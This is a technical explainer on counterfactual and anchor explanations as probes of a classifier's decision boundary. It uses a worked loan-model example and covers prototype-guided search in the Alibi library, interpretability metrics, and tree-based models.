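# Counterfactual and anchor explanations as probes of a classifier's decision boundary

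## Decision boundaries, counterfactuals and anchors

Counterfactual and anchor explanations both describe how a classifier treats a particular input. A classifier assigns every possible input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. If each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that lies across the boundary. An anchor is a rule that defines a region around the input in which the predicted class almost never changes.

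An invented lender with two features is simple enough to check by hand. It approves an application when

0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings − 1 > 0.

The two features are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1.5 on a common scale. The possible applications therefore fill a square, and the decision boundary is the straight line across it where the score is zero. The lender refuses everything on or below the line, about 46% of the square, and approves the rest. An applicant with 0.5 in income and 0.5 in savings has a score of 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.3, so the lender refuses her. Her distance from the boundary is the absolute value of her score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, so she is exactly 0.3 from the boundary.

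### Black-box access and the data distribution

Anyone who knows the lender's formula can see the whole boundary at once. An outsider usually has only black-box access, meaning she can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its internals. With two features, she can still make a usable map by querying a grid of 100 values per feature, which takes 10,000 queries. With twenty features, the same grid would take 10⁴⁰. Even exploring the area around a single input can take many queries. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, estimating how the output changes with each pixel takes 1,568 predictions, two per pixel, according to Seldon's *CFProto*, the documentation of one counterfactual method.

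If the outsider knows that the boundary is flat, as the lender's is, the number of queries she needs to locate it grows only in proportion to the number of features. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives the order as d log(1/ε) for d features and error ε. But the boundary of a neural network, or of several hundred decision trees voting together, has no such simple form, and a complete map of it would be too complicated for anyone to read. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets out the usual response, which is to "zoom in" on individual predictions instead of seeking a short description of the whole model. The resulting explanation describes the model in a neighbourhood of the input, and the size of that neighbourhood is a separate question.

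It also depends on the data distribution, meaning how often different inputs occur where the model is in use. For the invented lender, every point of the square is equally likely. Real data are less evenly spread. People with high incomes tend to have savings, and almost every possible arrangement of 784 pixels is noise rather than a digit. A classifier assigns a class even to noise, so its boundary runs through empty parts of the space as well as populated ones, and a fact about the boundary may not apply to any input the model will ever receive. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points to a well-known symptom, in which a barely visible change to a photograph can flip an image classifier's label, apparently because the changed image falls slightly outside the space of real images.

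### A point across the boundary, a box on one side

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the model puts in a different class, usually sought with as little change as possible. The standard example comes from Wachter and colleagues: a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and would have granted it had the income been £45,000. For a classifier h and an input x, the closest counterfactual is

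x′ = argmin ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x).

The refused applicant's shortest straight-line route to the boundary is perpendicular to it. This route adds 0.24 to her income and 0.18 to her savings and brings her to (0.74, 0.68), where the score is zero; any further step in that direction gets her the loan. But which route is shortest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the changes to each feature, this route has length 0.42, and raising income alone by 0.375 is shorter. A point just past the boundary on either route is a valid counterfactual because the model puts it in the other class. The income-only counterfactual is also sparse, meaning that it changes few features, which makes it easier to explain to an applicant. Wachter and colleagues recommend an additive measure of distance partly for this reason.

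An anchor is built out of predicates, conditions on one feature each. Seldon's *Anchors* offers "28 < Age < 50" as an example. In the definition that Ribeiro and colleagues gave in 2018, a set of predicates A is an anchor for the input x if x satisfies all of them and

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ,

where f is the model, z is a randomly altered input and τ is a threshold, 0.95 in their experiments. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision, the share of sampled inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction as x. Its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy the rule. Both numbers are relative to the perturbation distribution, the distribution from which the altered inputs come, and somebody has to choose it. When the features are numerical, the anchor is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

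For the refused applicant, a natural first anchor to try is "income at most 0.5". A third of the square satisfies it, but only 87.5% of that strip is refused, because a person with little income and large savings can still be approved. Adding "savings at most 1" raises the precision to 100%, because even the highest-scoring applicant in the smaller box, at its top right corner, scores exactly zero. It also reduces coverage to 22%. The lender refuses many people outside the box too, so the box's edges are not the decision boundary.

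*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced an older method, LIME, which samples altered inputs around a case, weights them by their closeness to it and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The linear model does not show where it stops applying, whereas an anchor's predicates state the region to which it applies, and a counterfactual is a single point that anyone with query access can check.

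### Where the two methods came from

Lawyers were arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it created no such binding right, but proposed that companies offer counterfactuals anyway. A counterfactual could help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without the company having to reveal its model's inner workings.

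Wachter and colleagues name a 2013 method by David Martens and Foster Provost as the nearest forerunner of their idea. It looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling the page "adult", but it could not add words or handle quantities such as income. Computer vision researchers were also already computing the smallest change that flips an image's label, as an attack on the classifier. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

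Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, presented a first version of anchors, called anchor-LIME, later in the same year in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). Their complaint about LIME was that even when a linear explanation is faithful near the case, its user cannot easily tell what "near" means. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a curve in one variable, where linear fits around the same point slope up or down depending on how wide a range they cover. In simulated tests on census incomes and hospital readmissions, anchors had better precision than LIME at every level of coverage. However, LIME has no coverage of its own, so the experimenters assigned it one by counting each explanation as valid for every case within a chosen distance. They also acknowledged that both data sets suited anchors, since two simple rules accounted for the model's behaviour on 65% of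 the inputs in the first and 81% in the second.

The 2016 version looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough. The 2018 paper maximised coverage instead of minimising rule length, and gave the search procedure that most later software follows.

### What an audit tests

An audit tests whether a model has a stated property, such as using a forbidden feature. Yadav and colleagues describe common auditing practice as somewhat ad hoc, usually relying on a separately assembled test set, so that it is unclear what passing would mean. In their formal version, one party keeps the model confidential. The auditor sends an input, receives the predicted class and an explanation of an agreed type, and repeats this until she is ready to decide whether the model has the property.

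Queries can establish whether a model has a property only if the property is testable, meaning that any two models that give the same output on every input either both have it or both lack it. Whether a model's outputs depend on savings is testable, but whether the lender trained it on records it had no right to hold is not, because a model trained on lawful records might behave identically.

Yadav and colleagues study feature sensitivity. A model is sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone can change the prediction for some input. Their examples include a loan model that may be using home zip codes as a stand-in for race and a lung cancer model that may be responding to pen marks on X-rays. One pair of queries can establish sensitivity. The invented lender refuses an applicant with an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.4, with a score of −0.04. Raising savings to 0.6 changes the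 score to 0.08, an approval, which shows that the lender uses savings. Failing to find such a pair is much weaker evidence that a model is insensitive to a feature, since the auditor may have tested the wrong inputs.

Feature sensitivity is also a narrow property. A model with no race column cannot be sensitive to race in this sense, no matter how heavily it weighs zip code, so the auditor has to know which feature to test. But she can interpret a positive result without knowing the data distribution, which she would need to know if she were comparing approval rates between groups.

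Wachter and colleagues saw counterfactual explanations as extra evidence for audits. They suggested "auditing APIs" through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals from a company, but they were cautious about what the answers would prove. One of their demonstrations was a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race, while those for white students did not. An auditor who had seen only the explanations for white students could have concluded that race played no part in the model. If a counterfactual found under their distance measures changes a person's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the treatment is independent of race. They thought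 large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be a better tool for uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

### Alibi

Alibi, a Python library developed by the British company Seldon, offers both methods through a common interface. *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an open-source collection of explanation algorithms for tables, text and images. Seldon classes its anchor and counterfactual methods as black-box, meaning that they need only the model's prediction function. But the gradient-based counterfactual searches also assume that the model is differentiable, so that its outputs vary smoothly with its inputs. Anchors for tabular data need a reference data set from which the explainer takes its bins and samples, so an outside auditor must be given that data as well as access to the model.

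The Alibi library is no longer open source. Seldon (2024) announced on 22 January that all future releases, beginning with version 0.9.5, would move from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to the Business Source License 1.1. Version 0.9.4, from July 2023, was the last released under Apache 2.0. According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the source code stays public and non-production use is free, but anyone who uses Alibi on models in production must buy a subscription, with a limited exception for non-profit educational institutions. Each version under the new licence reverts to Apache 2.0 four years after its release. Since Seldon defines production by where the model is running, an audit of a deployed model would presumably need the paid licence.

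Development of the alibi package has slowed to very little. The current release, 0.9.6, dates from 18 April 2024 according to the package's piwheels entry, and the main Python package index still had nothing newer in late November 2026. The project was still receiving changes and had 155 open issues in September 2025, when the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms last took its figures from the code repository. Bots submitted 22 of the 30 changes proposed over roughly the year to mid-2025, and the maintainers merged seven of the 30.

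SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported in June 2026 that TrueFoundry had bought Seldon. In *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, TrueFoundry's chief executive, Bajaj (2026), wrote that the company had acquired Seldon's "business and customers", but did not mention Alibi. Anyone who builds an audit on Alibi should pin its version and be prepared to repair it.

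## Searching for a counterfactual with gradients and class prototypes

The closest counterfactual has to change the predicted class. An input either meets this condition or doesn't, however close it is to the decision boundary, so the condition can't guide a search. Gradient methods replace it with a loss, a number that falls as the changed input gets closer to what the searcher wants. The gradient of the loss is its rate of change with respect to each feature. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and after some hundreds of steps the input has usually changed class. The resulting counterfactual depends on the terms in the loss, most of which researchers added to fix a fault in an earlier version.

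### Prediction and distance

Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms,

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the output the searcher wants and d is a measure of distance. The squared term is large while the output is far from the target, and the distance term grows with the size of the change. The weight λ settles how much distance is worth paying for a better output. Wachter and colleagues find the best x′ for one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again, until the output is close enough to the target.

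An outsider who can see the invented lender's score might aim for a score of 0.1 and measure distance by the squared length of the change. The refused applicant starts at −0.3, which is 0.4 short of the target. For a given λ, the best change closes a share λ/(1 + λ) of that gap. At λ = 1 it raises her score to −0.1, and the lender still refuses her. At λ = 3 she is exactly on the boundary, and at λ = 9 she has a score of 0.06 and gets the loan.

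The distance Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median) and sums the results. A change in a widely varying feature therefore counts for less, and a few extreme values in the data hardly affect the scale. The loss can have several local minima, points from which every small step increases it, so Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other minima can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

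### The capped class difference and the elastic net

The squared term needs a target number, and it goes on pulling the input towards that number after the class has changed. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used a term that compares the classes directly:

L_pred = max( p_old(x′) − p_other(x′), −κ ).

p_old is the model's score for the original class, and p_other is the highest score among the remaining classes. If a digit classifier gives an image 0.7 for "7" and 0.2 for "9", its next best class, the difference is 0.5. Once changes to the image make the two scores equal, the difference is zero and the image is on the decision boundary. With κ = 0 the term can fall no further, so past the boundary it has no gradient and only the rest of the loss guides the search. With a positive κ, the term keeps falling until the new class leads by κ, which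 puts the counterfactual deeper inside the new region.

They measured distance with the elastic net, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², where δ = x′ − x is the change. The first term, L₁, is the sum of the absolute changes. It favours sparse counterfactuals for the same reason that changing income alone gave the smaller distance for the refused applicant. The second term, L₂, is the sum of the squared changes, and it penalises one very large change more than several moderate ones.

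This loss belongs to the Contrastive Explanation Method, which gives two explanations of each prediction. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the predicted class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class. In one example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 changes the prediction to 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. Dhurandhar and colleagues' version is narrower because it allows only additions, whereas a counterfactual may also remove parts of the input.

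They tested the method on a large company's invoices, which a neural network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. For 45 randomly chosen invoices, procurement experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives as suitable grounds for the classification. This is evidence that the explanations agree with expert judgement, though the experts could rightly have rejected the explanations if the model had reasoned badly. Adding the pertinent negative changed the predicted class every time on all three of their data sets, because the selection rule admits only changes that do so.

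### Staying close to the data

With these terms alone, the smallest change that flips an image's label is often the kind of faint noise that serves as an attack on a classifier. The Contrastive Explanation Method therefore has a further term,

L_AE = γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂²,

where AE is an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. After training on ordinary data it rebuilds ordinary inputs well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error is a rough measure of strangeness, and the search pays for it at the rate γ. The term is optional. Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out for the invoices, because any permitted combination of feature values seemed reasonable, and for a set of 293 brain scans, because there were too few to train a good autoencoder.

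Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, point out that the autoencoder penalises inputs that are unlike the data as a whole, regardless of which class they are supposed to belong to. They give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms might lift the valuation above that figure. The altered house would not be unusual among houses in general, but it would be among those worth more than £500,000, which also tend to have more floor space. They also show a handwritten 5 that the search has altered so that the classifier labels it a 3. It still looks like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a clear 5.

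### How the prototype is made

Their own term pulls the changed input towards a class prototype, a typical point of the class it is supposed to join:

L_proto = θ‖ENC(x′) − proto‖₂².

ENC is the encoder, the half of the autoencoder that produces the code. The full loss is then

L = c·L_pred + β·L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto.

Computing the prototype takes four steps, all before the search begins:

1. The model labels the reference data. The true labels play no part, so the prototype of "9" is typical of what the model takes for a 9, mistakes included.
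2. The encoder converts every example, and the input under explanation, into a code.
3. Within each class, the method picks the K examples whose codes are nearest to the input's code and averages them. The average is the prototype of that class.
4. Leaving out the input's present class, the method chooses the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's code. That prototype is the search's destination.

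In Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, a worked example on handwritten digits, a small K typically leaves the counterfactual looking more like the original image and less like an average member of the new class. Van Looveren and Klaise found that raising K at first made the results more typical, because the average then included examples further from the boundary. Averaging the whole class made the results worse again, because the class also contains examples near other classes. They used K = 5 for digits. Alibi averages the whole class unless the user sets K.

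Alibi also chooses the class differently from the paper when the user does set K. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, it compares the average distance to the K nearest codes, whereas the paper compares the distance to their average. The two rules can disagree when one class is more spread out than another. Neither rule is needed if the user names the target class. For example, the class nearest to one of Seldon's sample 9s is 4, but the search produces a 7 when the user specifies 7 as the target.

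Without an encoder, the method works in the original feature space. It stores the examples of each class in a k-d tree, a data structure for looking up nearest neighbours quickly, and finds the k-th nearest example to the input in each tree. The closest of these across the other classes becomes the prototype, so the prototype is a real example from the reference data rather than an average. With Alibi's default of k = 1, it is the nearest example that the model assigns to another class.

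### Steps, shrinkage and the returned point

The weight c on the prediction term needs a separate search. If c is too small, the L₁ penalty cancels every change, and if it is too large, the counterfactual is no longer sparse. By default, Alibi runs ten rounds of 1,000 gradient steps each, starting with c at 10. If a round yields no valid counterfactual, Alibi multiplies c by ten and starts again from the original input. Once some value has succeeded, it tries the midpoint between the smallest value that worked and the largest that failed (or zero, if none has failed). For example, a run that fails at 10 and succeeds at 100 continues at 55, and if that also succeeds, it tries 32.5. Wachter and colleagues only raise λ, whereas Alibi also lowers c after a success, which gives the distance terms more influence and may produce a closer counterfactual.

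Each round uses FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, as its optimiser. FISTA takes a gradient step on every term except L₁, then applies L₁ separately to the change in each feature. This sets any change of size β or less to zero and shrinks every larger change by β. With β = 0.1, proposed changes of 0.05, −0.08 and 0.34 become 0, 0 and 0.24. FISTA then moves the point a little further in the direction it last moved, which speeds up the descent, and clips each feature to its permitted range.

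Alibi checks the predicted class after every step and returns the valid counterfactual with the smallest β·L₁ + L₂ across all rounds, which may not be the last point of the descent. The autoencoder and prototype terms affect which points the search visits, but not how Alibi ranks the valid ones.

Suppose that the nearest approved applicant in the lender's reference data has an income of 0.7 and savings of 1.1, and that the search for the refused applicant uses θ = 10, no prediction term and, for now, β = 0. The search moves straight from (0.5, 0.5) towards the approved applicant and settles ten elevenths of the way there. On the way, it crosses the boundary at about (0.62, 0.85), and if the steps are small, the returned counterfactual lies just past that point. The change has length 0.37, compared with 0.3 for the shortest route.

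This search fails with β at Alibi's default of 0.1. At the default learning rate of 0.01, the first step would add 0.12 to savings and 0.04 to income, but shrinkage removes the income change and reduces the savings change to 0.02. The savings change never reaches 0.1 however long the search runs, and the applicant would need another 0.5 if only savings changed. To succeed, the search would need a larger θ or a prediction term with enough weight. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the features. A β of 0.1 is modest for standardised features, but it would remove almost any change to a feature that ranges from 0 to 0.1.

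Alibi can also filter candidates by a trust score, which is the counterfactual's distance from the prototype of its old class divided by its distance from the prototype of its new one. A threshold of 1 admits only counterfactuals that are closer to the new class's prototype. The default threshold of 0 turns the filter off.

### Distances between categories

A gradient step can add 0.1 to an income but not to an occupation. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore give each category a number, chosen so that similar categories have similar numbers, and offer two measures of similarity.

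The Modified Value Distance Metric (MVDM) measures the distance between two categories using the model's predictions. It sums, over the classes, the absolute difference in how often the model assigns that class to examples in each category. If a model approves 70% of home owners and 30% of tenants, the distance is |0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7| = 0.8. The Association-Based Distance Metric (ABDM), Alibi's default, is based on the other features instead of the predictions. Two occupations are close under ABDM if the people who hold them have similar ages, education and hours of work. ABDM puts numerical features into bins, then compares how each of the other features is distributed in the two categories. It does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and adds up the results. On census data, ABDM arranged levels of education in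 a sensible order. It can fail when a feature is independent of the rest, and Van Looveren and Klaise suggest MVDM for such cases.

Multidimensional scaling then places the categories in a plane, roughly preserving the distances between them, and each category's number is its distance from a chosen origin. The search changes this number and converts the result back to the nearest category before querying the model. Because the number records only distance, two categories on opposite sides of the origin can have the same value, and the search will then treat them as neighbours.

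### Dropping the prediction term

Someone who has a neural network's weights can compute the gradient of L_pred by automatic differentiation, which takes little more computation than a prediction. With only black-box access, they have to estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each feature slightly. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, this takes 1,568 predictions per gradient step, or 784,000 for a round of 500 steps.

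Alibi's source code suggests that the real number can be twice as high. At each step, the code estimates the gradient at both the current candidate and the point that FISTA has carried forward, but only the second estimate affects the search. The `update_num_grad` setting is supposed to reduce the number of prediction calls by estimating gradients only every so many steps. It saves the intermediate points and sends them together, which reduces the number of calls but not the number of inputs, so it saves no money for an auditor who pays per input.

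Because L_proto already pulls the input towards another class, the searcher can delete L_pred and query the model only once per step, to check whether the class has changed. Labelling the reference data adds one query per example, but the labels can be reused in every search. Van Looveren and Klaise timed 100 black-box steps on digits at 54.64 seconds with the plain loss and 0.53 seconds with the prototype term in place of the prediction term. Without L_pred, the loss depends on the model only through the labels on the reference data, which affects what the result can show about the boundary.

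### What the ablations found

Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of the loss on handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with 98.6% test accuracy. They ran the search on 50 test images of each digit with three random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals per loss. IM1 and IM2 are their own interpretability scores, and lower is better.

| Terms in the loss | Mean time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 (×10) |
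|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, elastic net | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Prediction, elastic net, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Prediction, elastic net, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Prediction, elastic net, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Elastic net, prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Elastic net, autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

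Adding the prototype term to the plain loss cut the mean search time by 77%. Most of the time under the plain loss had gone into finding a workable range for c. The autoencoder term helped much less, and its effect on speed varied widely between cases. With the prototype term present, the scores were slightly worse with the autoencoder term than without it. However, Van Looveren and Klaise set θ to 100 when they combined the two terms and to 200 when they used the prototype term alone, so the lower weight on the prototype term may account for the difference.

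The second experiment used measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, with 30 features per case, and k-d trees instead of an encoder. The prototype term reduced the mean time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94. Deleting the prediction term reduced them further, to 0.22 seconds and 0.88. The experiment used 19 test cases with five random seeds each. Repeated searches on the same tumour provide little evidence of how the method would do on a different one, so these 95 counterfactuals are weaker evidence than counterfactuals for 95 different tumours would be.

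The plain loss gave the sparsest counterfactuals on both data sets, so the prototype term is a disadvantage if the explanation is for an applicant who wants a short answer. The tumour data contain a mean, a standard error and a worst value for each characteristic, and the extra changes made with the prototype term tended to involve several values of the same characteristic, such as the mean and worst radius. The plain loss changed fewer features but spread the changes over more characteristics. This can make a counterfactual less plausible, since it would be unusual for a tumour's worst radius to grow while its mean radius stayed the same.

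### Scoring interpretability with autoencoders

The speed results need no interpretation, but the claim that prototypes make counterfactuals more interpretable depends on IM1 and IM2. By "interpretable" Van Looveren and Klaise mean close to the training data, and in particular to the training data of the new class. They train one autoencoder on each class and another on all the classes together. Then

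IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖₂² / ( ‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖₂² + ε )

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖₂² / ( ‖x′‖₁ + ε ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IM1 is below 1 when the new class's autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual better than the old class's does. IM2 is low when the new class's autoencoder and the general one rebuild it in much the same way. The "3" that still looked like a 5 had an IM1 of 1.81, while a more convincing 6 made from the same image had 1.04.

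Taken at face value, the digit results are poor for all six losses. Even the best mean IM1 is 1.10, so the typical counterfactual still resembled its old class a little more than its new one. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the prototype term moves inputs towards typical members of the new class, and inputs then score better on IM1 for resembling those members.

Van Looveren and Klaise also ran a check that uses no autoencoder. For each digit, they used a statistical test to see whether each loss's counterfactuals matched real images of that digit worse than the best loss's did. Among the digits with more than 200 counterfactuals per loss, most of the significantly worse results came from the two losses without a prototype term. The plain loss did well when all ten digits were pooled, because its counterfactuals still looked like the images they had started from. As a group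 they resembled real digits, even though they didn't resemble the digits the classifier now took them for.

Other researchers have tested the scores, with conflicting results. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, trained the autoencoders on digits and then scored random images from a different data set. IM1 distinguished these images from real digits, but IM2 did not, and the researchers stopped using it. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) reports the opposite failure in two examples. The prototype method's counterfactuals were less realistic than a rival method's, and IM2 reflected this, but IM1 was much lower for the less realistic ones.

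The most thorough study is *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021), which used Alibi to run Wachter's method and the prototype method and compared both with its own generative method. It found that an almost entirely black image could get a better IM2 score than a recognisable 8, presumably because the black image contains so little to reconstruct. On photographs of faces, the three methods had nearly identical IM1 scores (0.98, 0.99 and 1.03), although the generative method's images were plainly more realistic.

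Their results also show that the scores mean little outside the set-up that produced them. When the pixels were rescaled from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and the autoencoders retrained to match, the prototype method's IM2 rose from 0.0053 to 0.0194 for the same counterfactuals. The formula accounts for part of the increase, because a black pixel adds 0.5 to ‖x′‖₁ on the first scale and nothing on the second. The generative method scored better on both scales, but comparing its 0.0147 on the second scale with the prototype method's 0.0053 on the first would make the prototype method look better.

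IM1 therefore seems usable for comparing averages on simple images when the same autoencoders score every method. It is not reliable for assessing single counterfactuals or comparing results from different papers, and IM2 is even less reliable. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose also reporting the share of counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier puts in the same class as the model being explained. Faint noise that changes one classifier's prediction often doesn't change another's. On digits, the share was 93% for their own method, 73% for Wachter's and 38% for the prototype method.

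That last figure casts doubt on the prototype method as well as on its scores, but the settings are uncertain. Hvilshøj and colleagues report using Alibi's default parameters, and in the current source code the default weight on the prototype term is zero. If they left it there, they were not testing prototypes. Schut and colleagues, who did set θ to 100 in their digit experiment, also got disappointing results from Alibi's implementation. The prototype method's mean IM1 on digits was 1.12, no better than the 1.11 of an adversarial attack. On the breast cancer data it was 2.81, where Van Looveren and Klaise had reported 0.94. Schut and colleagues picked the target class at random for each digit, which makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the breast cancer result, because that data has only two classes. They also object that nearly every term in the loss has a weight to tune.

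### CounterfactualProto in use

Alibi's implementation is a class called `CounterfactualProto`. For a neural network with eight numerical features, a short call with k-d trees looks like this:

```python
explainer = CounterfactualProto(
    model, shape=(1, 8), feature_range=(lowest, highest),
    use_kdtree=True, theta=10., beta=0.1, c_init=1., c_steps=10)
explainer.fit(reference_data)
result = explainer.explain(case, k=1)
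print(result.cf["class"], result.cf["X"])
```

`fit` labels the reference data and builds the trees, and `explain` runs the search on one case. Passing a prediction function instead of the model switches to black-box gradients, and `c_init=0., c_steps=1` removes the prediction term. The main settings are these:

| Setting | Role | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `kappa` | lead κ at which the prediction term stops | 0 |
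| `beta` | weight on L₁ and shrinkage threshold | 0.1 |
| `gamma` | weight on the autoencoder term | 0 |
| `theta` | weight on the prototype term | 0 |
| `c_init`, `c_steps` | starting value of c, number of rounds | 10, 10 |
| `max_iterations` | gradient steps per round | 1,000 |
| `feature_range` | lowest and highest permitted values | ±10¹⁰ |

Prototypes take effect only if `theta` is positive, even when the user has chosen `use_kdtree`. Seldon sets both `gamma` and `theta` to 100 for digits, and recommends testing how robust the settings are in any new application. It also warns that an explainer's settings stay fixed for the rest of the session, even if the user creates a new explainer, unless she clears TensorFlow's global state. An auditor who tries several values of `theta` without clearing it may get the same explainer each time.

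Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on California housing dataset* applies nearly the same call to a network that predicts whether house prices in a district are above the median. For one district below the median, the search reduced the average household from 2.68 people to 1.77 and moved the district from latitude 35.14 to 34.82, about 35 kilometres south. The other six features stayed essentially the same. The counterfactual is valid and sparse, and it shows that this combination of household size and latitude changes the prediction, but it is not useful as advice because a district cannot move.

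The obvious remedy is to hold latitude fixed. Van Looveren and Klaise write that fixing selected features at their original values gives counterfactuals a person can act on. But `CounterfactualProto` cannot restrict which features change, which Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as a known issue. Correcting this requires rewriting the code for TensorFlow 2, which the FAQ says is not currently a priority. In the meantime, Seldon recommends CFRL, another counterfactual method in the library, which uses reinforcement learning and allows such constraints.

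Because `CounterfactualProto` depends on TensorFlow 1, the user must disable TensorFlow 2 behaviour before running it, and then cannot run CFRL in the same Python session. The method also doesn't work on decision trees or their ensembles, because their outputs are flat almost everywhere and the prediction term therefore provides no gradient for the search.

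## Counterfactuals for tree models, text and language models

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with three small decision trees that vote. The first votes to approve if income is above 0.6, the second if savings are above 0.9, and the third if income is above 0.8. Two votes are enough for a loan. The applicant with 0.5 in income and 0.5 in savings gets none, and no small change to her application, such as raising income to 0.51 or savings to 0.55, affects the model's output.

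A decision tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so its output is constant until an input crosses one, and then it jumps. The same is true of a random forest, which combines many trees by voting or averaging their scores, and of boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The gradient of all these models is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the thresholds.

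### Why gradient search fails on trees

For the refused applicant, the capped class difference is 1 − 0 = 1 and stays at 1 after any small step. The distance terms are smallest when the input is unchanged, so the search never leaves its starting point. Raising the weight on the prediction term tenfold after a failed round doesn't help, because the term's gradient is still zero.

Estimating the gradient from queries doesn't help. With the default step of 0.01 in Seldon's version of Wachter's method, every estimate around the refused applicant is zero. If her income were 0.595, raising it by 0.01 would cross the first tree's threshold, but lowering it by 0.01 would not. A third of the votes would change across a gap of 0.02, giving a slope of about 17, which doesn't predict how the votes would change with larger increases in income.

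A failed search on a tree model therefore gives no evidence about where the boundary lies. The applicant would get her loan if her income alone rose above 0.8, so an auditor would be wrong to take the failed search as a sign that the refusal was firm. Seldon warns of this failure for all three of Alibi's gradient-based counterfactual methods and recommends CFRL instead. A search that uses the prototype term without the prediction term gets its direction from the reference data, so in principle it could still cross a tree's boundary, but Seldon makes no exception for it.

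Another remedy is to smooth the trees. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) runs a gradient search on a probabilistic approximation of the ensemble to find counterfactuals for the original model. Building the approximation requires access to the trees, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

### How CFRL works

*Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes counterfactuals with reinforcement learning (CFRL). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. CFRL uses it to train a neural network that produces counterfactuals, instead of running a new search for every case, as earlier methods do. The network learns only from the classes that the classifier returns, so the classifier can be of any kind.

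Training works as follows:

1. The program trains an autoencoder on the reference data and then keeps its weights fixed. The space of possible codes is the latent space.
2. For each example, the program picks a target class at random, along with random limits on how each feature may change. The actor, the network that proposes counterfactuals, receives the example's code, its present class, the target class and the limits, and outputs a new code.
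3. The decoder turns the new code into an input. A further step clips each number to its permitted range and picks each category from the permitted ones.
4. The model classifies the result. The reward is 1 if the model returns the target class and 0 otherwise.
5. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward for a proposed code.
6. The actor changes its weights to lower the loss −Q + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_consistency, where Q is the critic's prediction.

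The sparsity term adds up the changes to numerical features and counts the changed categories. The consistency term penalises any difference between the code the actor proposed and the code obtained by encoding the finished counterfactual, which helps keep counterfactuals close to the data.

The critic gets around the zero gradient of the true reward, which jumps between 0 and 1. The critic is a neural network, so its predicted reward varies smoothly with the proposed code, and the actor can learn from its gradient. For the first 100 steps, the program tries random codes instead of the actor's. After that, it adds random noise to the actor's codes so that the critic continues to learn about codes the actor would not have produced.

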